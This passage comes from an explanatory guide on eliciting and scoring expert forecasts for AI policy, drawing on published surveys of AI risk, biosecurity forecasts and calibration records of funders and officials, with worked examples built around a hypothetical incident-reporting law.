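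Experts' written explanations can reveal problems with a question that their ratings alone would not show. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks, including harm to AI systems themselves. Their scale had no category for that harm, so they told the experts to adapt the one for human rights. The written comments showed that people had understood the question in different ways, and the researchers left the ratings for this risk out of their main charts. If they had collected only numbers, they would have published an average of answers to several different questions.

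### Who is on the panel

The mix of experts surveyed can determine the result. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts to rate 98 statements about thresholds, the points at which a developer should do more to assess or reduce risk, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One statement was that regulators should use the amount of computation used in training to identify systems for closer scrutiny. Private-sector respondents averaged −0.17, while everyone else averaged 0.79.

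About 22% of the respondents worked in the private sector, so the two groups' averages combine to 0.58, which looks like moderate support. If each group's average stayed the same, the combined average would be 0.31 for a panel drawn half from companies and about 0.02 for one drawn four-fifths from companies.

Even the gap between the groups is uncertain. In this comparison, all of Schuett and colleagues' private-sector averages are multiples of 1/12, and all the averages for the other group are multiples of 1/33. This suggests that the comparison includes about 12 people from companies and 33 from elsewhere, far fewer than the 166 in the survey.

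For the reporting law, the foundation would want security engineers from AI developers, people who have run reporting schemes in aviation or data protection, at least one committed opponent of the bill and a few forecasters with good records. It should publish their interests and, if the groups disagree, give a result for each. It should also report how it found the experts. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about that risk than other experts are.

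### Delphi and IDEA

In a *Delphi study*, a method RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire alone, see a summary of the group's anonymous answers and then answer again. Because nobody knows who said what, a junior engineer can contradict a famous professor, and the professor can change their mind without embarrassment.

Saeri and colleagues ran three survey rounds between September and November 2025. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. In the later rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers along with the written reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The researchers filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically. This saved time, but an expert who left the answers untouched appeared to confirm them.

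When experts' answers move closer together between rounds, the experts may have learned from each other, or the minority may simply have conformed. The analyst can ask anyone who makes a large change to explain it. The new figure is more credible if the expert learned something relevant, such as that insurers already demand this monitoring, than if they changed their answer only because it was far from the median.

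Researchers in Australia developed the *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which is similar but lets the experts talk to each other. Experts study the question and give private estimates, then see the group's anonymous figures and discuss them while a facilitator asks for evidence on both sides. They then give second private estimates, which don't have to agree, and the analyst usually averages these with equal weights.

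In the IDEA protocol, experts estimate a quantity by giving the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. Suppose an expert expects the reporting office to receive 20 to 80 reports in its first year, with a best guess of 40 and 60% confidence in the range. An analyst can't directly compare this range with one that another expert gives at 90% confidence, so analysts usually rescale every range to the same confidence, often 80%. For the first expert, the lower end becomes 40 − (40 − 20) × 80/60, or about 13, and the upper end becomes 40 + (80 − 40) × 80/60, or about 93. This correction is rough because it assumes that the width of a range is proportional to the confidence in it.

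Discussion helps when experts disagree because they know different facts. It may help less when they interpret the same facts differently. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger of AI, to find out why they disagreed. Saeri and colleagues recommend the same approach for disputes that their three rounds exposed but could not resolve.

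### Cooke's method

Delphi and IDEA usually give each expert the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they do on test questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each question, an expert gives a median, a number that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a number that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 test questions, about one true answer should fall below the expert's low figure, nine between the low figure and the median, nine between the median and the high figure, and one above the high figure. Suppose the counts are 1, 8, 10 and 1 for expert A, and 4, 6, 6 and 4 for expert B. B was too confident, because eight true answers fell outside B's ranges when only about two should have.

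Cooke turns this into a calibration score, the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. It is about 0.97 for A and 0.006 for B. He multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. If A's information score is 1 and B's is 2, their weights are 0.97 and 0.012, so A gets about 99% of the total weight. In practice, analysts often set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to experts below it.

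The method discourages people from sounding more certain than they are. Its weakness for AI policy is the choice of test questions. An analyst could ask how many data-breach reports a regulator received in a given year, or what share of them arrived late. Someone who answers well may also be good at predicting the number of AI incident reports, but their answers are much weaker evidence that they can judge whether the law prevents a catastrophe.

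### Eleven measures, 24 experts

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND Delphi panel in which 24 US-based experts assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds in January and February 2025. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest.

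The reporting bill resembles the most popular category, incentives to disclose, in its aim, but it uses compulsion, as the least popular categories do. An incentive might be legal protection for researchers who report flaws, which Romanosky and colleagues recommend, whereas the bill would create a duty. It would therefore not be quite fair for a campaigner to quote the top result in support of the bill, or for an opponent to quote the bottom one against it.

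"Promising" also covers two judgements, whether a measure is desirable and whether it is feasible. The panel was unsure about both for most categories, and grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. It thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Suppose one measure scores 5 out of 5 for desirability and 1 for feasibility, and another scores 3 for both. Both average 3, but a foundation that pays for campaigns might prefer the first because it hopes to make the measure more feasible. An official who needs a bill to pass this year would choose the second.

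Feasibility ratings also go out of date faster. The panel finished seven months before California enacted SB 53, and RAND published the results six months after that. The panel's doubts were mainly about the federal government, and Romanosky and colleagues suggest looking to states and voluntary action, so state laws like SB 53 don't refute those doubts. But a reader in late 2026 should treat the ratings as a view of US politics in early 2025.

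The growing scepticism could be a result of people dropping out of the panel, so it is worth checking how many of the 24 answered in the last round. Suppose 12 members of a panel think a measure is feasible and 12 do not, and then six of those who think it feasible drop out. The share who think it feasible falls from 50% to 33%, although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing only the people who answered both rounds avoids this error.

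For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European experts in 2024. They used a *Policy Delphi*, a variant of the Delphi method meant to map disagreements instead of producing a consensus. The experts rated separately, on five-point scales, how desirable and how probable various developments were. They tended to rate desirable policies, such as greater citizen participation, as improbable. They also largely agreed that whether AI rules last will depend more on enforcement than on technical details.

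Only 12 of the 19 people in the second round of that study had taken part in the first, and Ojanen and colleagues gave them general findings instead of the full first-round results. They did this to hear more views, but as a result, differences between the rounds are weak evidence of whether anyone was persuaded. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

### When experts agree with everything

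Other surveys have asked experts what they think of a list of measures. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), 51 experts said how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. On average, they agreed with all 50. That is useful to a company that doubts whether anyone supports a practice, but a funder with money for three projects learns almost nothing from it, because respondents could agree with every statement without having to choose between them.

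A 2024 survey of 76 experts, in fields from AI safety to critical infrastructure, had a similar result. The respondents considered a broad range of 27 measures both effective and technically feasible. They rated incident reporting and independent audits before release among the highest, while RAND's panel placed mandatory audits near the bottom. These results are compatible because an audit may be technically easy, and effective if carried out, yet unlikely to become a legal requirement.

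An older survey used a question closer to the decision a funder faces. In late 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked people who worked on AI governance how they would feel about money going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and it published the answers in 2023. This question let respondents express doubts about funding a worthy goal that was already well funded or likely to backfire. Most respondents came from one community concerned with the long-term future, so the answers show what that community wanted before the recent wave of AI laws.

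| Survey | Number who answered | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2022–23 | 107 of 229 | How they would feel about funding for 53 goals |
| *Towards best practices in AGI safety* | 51 of 92 | Agreement with 50 statements |
| Ojanen and colleagues | 29 of 203 | Probability, desirability and importance of European policies |
| Survey of mitigations, 2024 | 76 | Effectiveness and technical feasibility of 27 measures |
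| Schuett and colleagues | 166 of 379 | Agreement with 98 statements |
| Romanosky and colleagues | 24 | Desirability and feasibility of 11 categories |

Schuett and colleagues' respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56 out of 2) and most firmly rejected letting AI companies alone set them (−1.43). They were much more divided over practical choices, such as whether to base some thresholds on training computation and whether crossing one should pause development. An official drafting a law needs answers to these practical questions, so the broad agreement on principles is less helpful than it looks.

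One survey result bears on the reporting law. Most participants thought that a company that crosses a threshold should disclose this publicly and inform the main stakeholders. Private-sector respondents also agreed on average that the company should tell an independent public body, but less strongly than everyone else (0.5 compared with 1.33). However, the researchers never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that they were. Only 116 people reached the end, so the later answers come from the more patient respondents.

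### How much would safeguards help?

Saeri and colleagues asked experts for each forecast under two scenarios. Governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks in "business as usual", but make cost-effective efforts to reduce them in "pragmatic mitigations". Under pragmatic mitigations, the average probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 fell from 21.5% to about 12%, and the probability of one from competition between developers fell from about 17% to 7%.

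Legislators could not enact the second scenario, because it specifies no measures. The researchers kept the description short to avoid steering people towards particular numbers, and they concede that different experts may have had different policies in mind. One may have imagined a reporting law and another an international treaty. The falls therefore show that experts think some policy would help, but not which one.

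A study of biological risks was more specific. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes how 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. These are the median expert's answers:

- With no further assumptions, the chance was 0.3%.
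- If AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, it was 1.25%.
- If two safeguards were also in place, it was 0.4%.

One safeguard was for AI companies to keep their models' weights private and protect the models against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a model's restrictions. The other was a law requiring firms that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together they removed 0.85 of the 0.95 points that AI had added, or about nine-tenths. An official can at least see what to propose, though the 0.4% does not show what screening alone would achieve. The figures are also conditional forecasts, so they may not measure the effect of the safeguards themselves.

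The experts were worse at predicting AI progress. They gave a 1.5% chance of the epidemic if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, and most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched that team in April 2025, within months of the survey. Anyone who quotes 0.3% as the experts' view of the present risk is therefore relying on people who mostly thought this capability was years away.

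Replacing 0.3% with 1.5% would be too simple. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial in which people attempted three core laboratory tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and AI. The median forecaster expected 12% to succeed without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 7% and 5%. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028.

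Experts underestimated how soon AI would pass a demanding test and overestimated how much it would help people with laboratory work in mid-2025. Newer models may help more. To avoid confusing test scores with practical help, an analyst should ask separately how well AI will score on tests, what people will be able to do with it and how much harm will follow.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Comparing these results with the two studies above shows that a headline such as "experts see a 10% chance of disaster" means little without a definition of "disaster".

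| Source | Event | Period | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy, from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2025 to 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from AI | By the end of 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | AI kills over 10% of the world's population within five years | By 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid (medians) |
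| Forecasting Research Institute, biosecurity | A human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3% (median) |

A financial loss of $100 billion meets the first two definitions even if nobody dies, while the third requires roughly 800 million deaths. The estimates are also different kinds of average. If nine experts say 5% and one says 90%, the median is 5% but the mean is 13.5%.

Some forecasts are conditional and need converting before use. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the smaller event would happen by 2035 if it happened by 2050 at all. They put the chance of it happening by 2050 at 62%, so their medians imply about a 31% chance by 2035 (0.62 × 0.5).

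Saeri and colleagues' best-known result is that 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The researchers did not ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. If the risks were independent, that chance would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If the catastrophes always happened together, it would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%.

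They also say that their figures summarise the panel's beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, states in a headline finding that 18 domains "carry" such a probability. The text below the headline attributes the judgement to experts, but someone who copies only the headline will present an opinion as a measurement.

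### Two lessons in wording from LEAP

In LEAP's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that risk is roughly five times higher with rapid progress. That is true of the medians for 2050 (5% compared with 1%) and 2100, but for 2030 the medians are 1% and 0.08%, a factor of more than twelve.

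To get one overall figure, a reader would need the probability of each scenario. LEAP's survey instead asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest to reality. An early LEAP report described the answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. After readers objected, the institute changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

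Two experts could both answer 23% while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. One might think there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that every panelist will recognise it, and otherwise expect nobody to choose that scenario. The other might be certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. Nobody can recover their probabilities from that answer, so it can't be used to weight the 2% and the 10%.

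The institute had a good reason to ask the odd question of how the panel would vote. No official body will announce in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", but a panel vote can settle the forecasts. A survey could ask experts for both the vote they expect and their own probability.

In the ninth wave, the institute also asked experts when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. By the institute's criteria, the event had still not happened, because Anthropic had already released both models.

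The ruling follows the wording, and changing the criteria afterwards would have been worse. But the recorded answer, "not yet", would mislead an official who wanted to know how soon governments would start restricting powerful models. Writing several related questions in advance would avoid this, for example on blocking a release, withdrawing a model and limiting who may use it. Some of the forecasters who expected a late date had argued that governments usually regulate the use of a technology and not its release, so their written reasons anticipated the order better than any date could.

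### What a median hides

A panel's forecasts can vary widely because each expert is unsure or because confident experts disagree. LEAP's median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 is $70 billion if AI progress is rapid. The experts also see a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more, which shows uncertainty within their own forecasts. In an earlier wave, the median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 25% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040. The top quarter of experts expected 50% and the bottom quarter 10%, so here the experts disagreed with each other, and their reasons might explain why.

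Measures of consensus may also partly reflect the rating scale. Saeri and colleagues count a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers lie within one point of the median and more than 60% are exactly on it. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable" (5 out of 5), 81% of ratings met this test, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Experts may really agree more about extreme cases, but they can't give a rating above 5, so the scale itself may produce part of the difference.

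Comparing medians can also exaggerate a change. Suppose three experts put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.1%, 0.3% and 5%. When told to assume a new AI capability, they answer 0.2%, 1.25% and 5%. The median rises by 0.95 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.25%, yet two of the three experts changed their estimates by 0.1 points or less. To find how much risk the typical expert thinks the capability adds, the analyst has to calculate each expert's change first and then take the median of those changes, which here is 0.1 points.

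For the reporting law, suppose the foundation asks ten experts how large the backfire would be if it happened. Their answers, in percentage points a year, are 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The median is 0.1, well below the 0.3 at which the law becomes harmful, and under the earlier assumptions the grant would be worth $1.2 million a year. But no expert gave an answer between 0.1 and 0.4, and a report that gave only the median and the grant's value would omit this gap.

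Suppose the six with low figures believe that companies monitor their systems for their own security and will continue whatever the law says, while the other four have watched company lawyers discourage engineers from writing things down. Based on the average answer in each group, the grant is worth about $1.5 million a year if the six are right and does about $1.7 million of harm a year if the four are. The foundation could not learn which group is right by averaging their answers, and asking ten more people might only produce two larger groups. The foundation could investigate how lawyers behaved after earlier disclosure laws, or insist on the monitoring standard, which would cost little if the six are right.

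## Score past forecasts and correct for the errors found

The foundation's ten experts split six to four over whether a reporting law would make companies put less effort into looking for incidents. Nobody can tell yet which group is right, but the foundation can check how accurate each group has been on questions whose answers are now known. It can do the same for its own staff and use the errors it finds to correct their next estimates.

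### The Brier score and its three parts

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better. An analyst who gives a bill a 70% chance of passing scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

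Exaggerating confidence worsens an analyst's expected score under this rule. An analyst who is 70% confident and says so can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% instead would give 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

To see what kind of mistake a forecaster makes, put forecasts with similar probabilities into groups and split the score:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

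- *Miscalibration* is the average squared gap between the probability stated in each group and the share of that group that came true.
- *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's share and the share of all the events that happened. More is better, which is why it has a minus sign.
- *Base-rate uncertainty* is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened. The forecaster can't change it except by choosing other questions.

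Two hypothetical officers each forecast whether the same 100 grants will succeed, and 50 do. The first gives every grant a 50% chance, so their forecasts are perfectly calibrated but have no resolution, and score 0.25. The second gives 80% to fifty grants, of which 40 succeed, and 20% to the rest, of which 10 succeed. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but have a resolution of 0.3² = 0.09 and score 0.16. A funder with money for fifty grants would get 40 successes by following the second officer and about 25 by following the first.

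Easy questions also produce good scores. If only 5% of a certain kind of bill ever passes, an analyst who says 5% every time will score about 0.05 without knowing anything about any particular bill. It is best to compare an analyst's score with the score from forecasting the base rate every time on the same questions.

### Two funders check their own forecasts

Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, invited staff who recommended a grant to attach predictions, such as an 80% chance that they would want to renew it. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 and scored 743 of them as true or false, according to Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* Slides for a workshop that June, Prieto's *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), split the average score into its parts:

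0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

The square root of 0.004 is about 0.06, so the staff's stated probabilities were typically about six percentage points away from the true frequencies, which is good calibration. Resolution was only 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. The forecasts' squared error was 13% lower than it would have been if the staff had given every event the base rate.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true |
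|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Each band includes its upper end, so a forecast of exactly 80% is in the 70–80% band. More than two-fifths of the forecasts lie between 50% and 80%, but the share that came true rises by only five points across that range. A committee comparing a milestone forecast at 60% with one forecast at 80% would have learned very little from the difference.

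Prieto cites Luke Muehlhauser's explanation that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on how little they know, but must gather facts about the particular grant to improve resolution. Most of the forecasts took seconds or minutes. Prieto was unsure whether spending longer on them would be worthwhile, since the staff had other work and calibration alone is useful.

The clearest overconfidence was in forecasts above 90%, where five of eight events happened. Even if each event had exactly a 90% chance, three or more of the eight would fail to happen only about 4% of the time. The evidence is weaker than the 4% figure suggests, because anyone who looks at ten probability bands will tend to notice the worst one.

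The staff usually scored their own predictions, since they were the ones in touch with the grantee. Suppose an officer made 100 forecasts at 70%, of which 60 clearly came true, 25 failed and 15 are arguable. If the officer counts ten of the arguable ones as true, the forecasts appear perfectly calibrated. A strict outsider who counts none of them would find that only 60% came true. Prieto worried about this sort of gaming, even if people do it unconsciously. But outside scorers may lack the background to judge a detailed prediction, confidentiality may rule them out, and their questions can annoy grantees.

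Missing scores are another problem. Of the 1,345 predictions that were ready to score, 487 were overdue and staff had marked another 115 "not assessed", some because the wording was too vague. Many of the overdue predictions were about active grants that might be renewed, which may well have been going better than average.

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports a similar pattern in 198 resolved forecasts, out of 660 the charity evaluator made from 2021 to 2023. Events it thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than it expected, and events it thought likely happened somewhat less often. In the 10–20% band, for example, the average forecast was 17%, but 25% of the events happened.

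GiveWell learned more from the forecasts it could not score. It had given a 60% chance that by April 2023 its best estimate of a water-treatment programme's value would be at least six to eight times that of giving people cash, but by then it did not have enough new data to update the estimate. Staff had often been too optimistic about how soon they and the organisations they funded would finish their work. An analyst who expects a reporting office to publish useful warnings "within a year" should allow for the same mistake.

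### Overconfidence among officials

People in government rarely see their forecasts scored. Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). They made 63,130 judgements, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

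When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything.

They did know something, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But their overconfidence cancelled out the value of what they knew, which is the reverse of Open Philanthropy's problem. Overconfidence is easier to correct, and 96% of them would have improved their scores by being less certain of every answer.

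Friedman showed a random subset of participants how overconfident earlier groups had been. After about two minutes of reading, they averaged a score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not see the material (lower is better). Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. This brief training helped, but the trained group still scored worse than someone who always says 50%.

The officials were also too ready to believe whichever statement they saw. For example, half of them might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance of the reverse. The two groups' average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs of questions the sum averaged 110%. A foundation could correct for this bias when assessing the reporting law by asking half its reviewers for the chance that the law works and half for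 the chance that it does not. If the average answers are 66% and 44%, scaling them to add up to 100% gives a 60% chance that the law works.

These were quick answers to a survey, and officials may do better when they analyse a real decision. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were, by contrast, underconfident. So it would be a mistake to cut every official's 90% to 57%. The correction should be based on the forecaster's own record, or the record of people doing the same work.

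### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics from 169 superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions. Four of those 38 concerned AI's results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

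Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So they had not underestimated progress in every technology, and shifting all their forecasts towards faster progress would have made the climate ones worse.

Later scorings include more kinds of forecaster:

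| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad when it did | Reached in July 2025 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | September 2026 |
| 421 survey respondents | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 41% |
| The same respondents | 62% on Cybench, a test of computer hacking, by the end of 2025 | 82% |
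| The same respondents | $16 billion in combined yearly revenue for three AI companies | $30 billion |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 | 85% on a coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Benjamin Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |

The first row comes from the tournament. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers its 421 respondents, whom the organisers recruited largely through an AI newsletter and social media. Half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. The respondents as a group came close on most benchmarks, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half and expected public concern about AI to rise much more than it did.

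The two rows on mathematics come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances that company leaders expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. Some of the forecasts Todd scores are his own, but he reports his misses, including the 7% chance he gave to AI solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

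He also explains that he went wrong because in early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster progress would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between. The faster trend continued. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. An analyst forecasting AI capability should therefore write down where the recent trend leads before adjusting that estimate.

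By contrast, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts measured progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Todd reports that by October 2026, events had moved at 70–90% of that pace.

The people with the best short-term records in the tournament did not agree about long-term risk, so others cannot settle the question by following them. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the risks by 2100. Superforecasters and experts also scored almost the same overall, despite the experts' advantage on AI. Superforecasters expected AI to progress too slowly, which is a reason to doubt their next benchmark forecast, but the tournament provides no measured support for dismissing their low estimates of extinction risk because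 of that error.

### The twelve ideas three years on

Muehlhauser gave no probabilities for his twelve ideas from April 2023, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Readers can still check which of them governments adopted.

| Idea | Closest US measure | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on frontier models | A federal rule on model weights, January 2025. An order restricting foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, June 2026 | The government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The later order covered one company |
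| Tracking chips and licensing large clusters | President Biden's 2023 executive order made companies report large clusters, without a licence | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Licensing frontier models | The same order made companies report large training runs, without a licence | Revoked with the rest |
| Information security | California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased models | In force, as a duty to disclose and not a security standard |
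| Testing and independent audits | SB 53 makes them publish summaries of their risk assessments | In force, without a duty to hire an auditor |
| Incident reporting | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Enacted by the states. Federal bills followed in mid-2026 |
| Rapid shutdown | California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models | Vetoed in 2024 |

Congress had not enacted the ideas on chip security features, antitrust or liability by the end of 2025. The remaining two, funding for safety research and for defensive security research, are hard to score because the list gives no amount or date. One scorer could count a single new grant programme as success, while another could require at least a billion dollars.

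The number adopted depends on the counting rule. If a partial version in any US jurisdiction at any time counts, six were adopted: export controls, the two kinds of tracking, security, testing and incident reporting. If only a lasting federal requirement in the form he described counts, none of those six qualifies. A forecaster who had given each of the six a 30% chance would have a poor Brier score of 0.49 on them under the loose rule and a good score of 0.09 under the strict one.

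The prediction markets that Andre Ferretti opened on the twelve ideas run to 2028, so they have not yet been tested. Traders are betting on whether "the US" will adopt each idea, and they need to know whether three state laws would count. Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* had a similar weakness. It covered laws or orders meant to stop companies publishing dangerous models, and was to be decided in the "spirit of the question". It resolved to no.

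A later question, about 2026, has much more precise criteria. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* counts rules on incident reporting and safety evaluations if they apply because of a model's general capability, and excludes rules on privacy, copyright and federal purchasing. In mid-2026, 820 forecasters answering the same question on Metaculus put the chance at 21%. Such figures deserve some trust. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

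Muehlhauser claimed that the ideas would reduce existential risk on average, and the table provides no evidence for or against that. Incident reporting has the best adoption record, yet California's version did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The revoked order may or may not have been useful while it was in force. A funder who counts enacted laws as successes is measuring its lobbying, and will tend to favour easily passed laws over effective ones.

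### How far ahead anyone can be scored

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts of ten years or more have been. He learned surprisingly little from the historical record. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One, made in 1964, was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate "reliable" is. Others are precise, but nobody collected the data needed to check them. Most come without a stated confidence or a simple baseline for comparison. In the best-known long-range studies he could find, nobody involved went back to check the results.

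Some of these faults persist in shorter forecasts. The State of AI Report, an annual review, does more than most commentators by publicly grading its predictions. Of the 69 it has graded, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But the predictions came without probabilities, so readers can't tell whether 48% full hits is a good result, which depends on how likely the predictions were to come true.

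The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for political and economic forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Few of the ten-year questions had come due by 2005, so the results he published that year mostly covered forecasts one to five years ahead. Accuracy fell towards chance across that range, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected from the way people cite the study. Open Philanthropy's forecasts showed no clear decline in accuracy at longer ranges, but its staff chose their questions and may have avoided distant ones that looked hard.

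For rare catastrophes, scoring past forecasts takes too long to show which expert is right, even with perfect records. If one expert puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%, ten years without one have a 90% chance under the first estimate and a 99% chance under the second. Such a decade therefore favours the second expert by only about 1.1 to 1. It would take about 330 years without a catastrophe to favour that expert by 20 to 1, and throughout that time both experts' Brier scores would be almost perfect and almost identical.

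Forecasters can build a record on adoption within a year or two, and on compliance within a few years of a law coming into force. They can check forecasts about AI capabilities within months, as new models come out. Estimates of the law's effect on catastrophes have to rest on argument, supported by how accurate forecasts about the earlier steps have been.

### A forecast log

A log for the reporting law might begin with these entries, whose probabilities are invented.

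| Link in the argument | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Will the governor sign the bill by the end of 2027? | 50% |
| Compliance | Of the serious incidents that victims or researchers make public in the law's first two years, will developers have reported more than half to the office on time? | 80% |
| Use of the reports | Will at least five developers confirm that they fixed a weakness after a warning from the office in those two years? | 75% |
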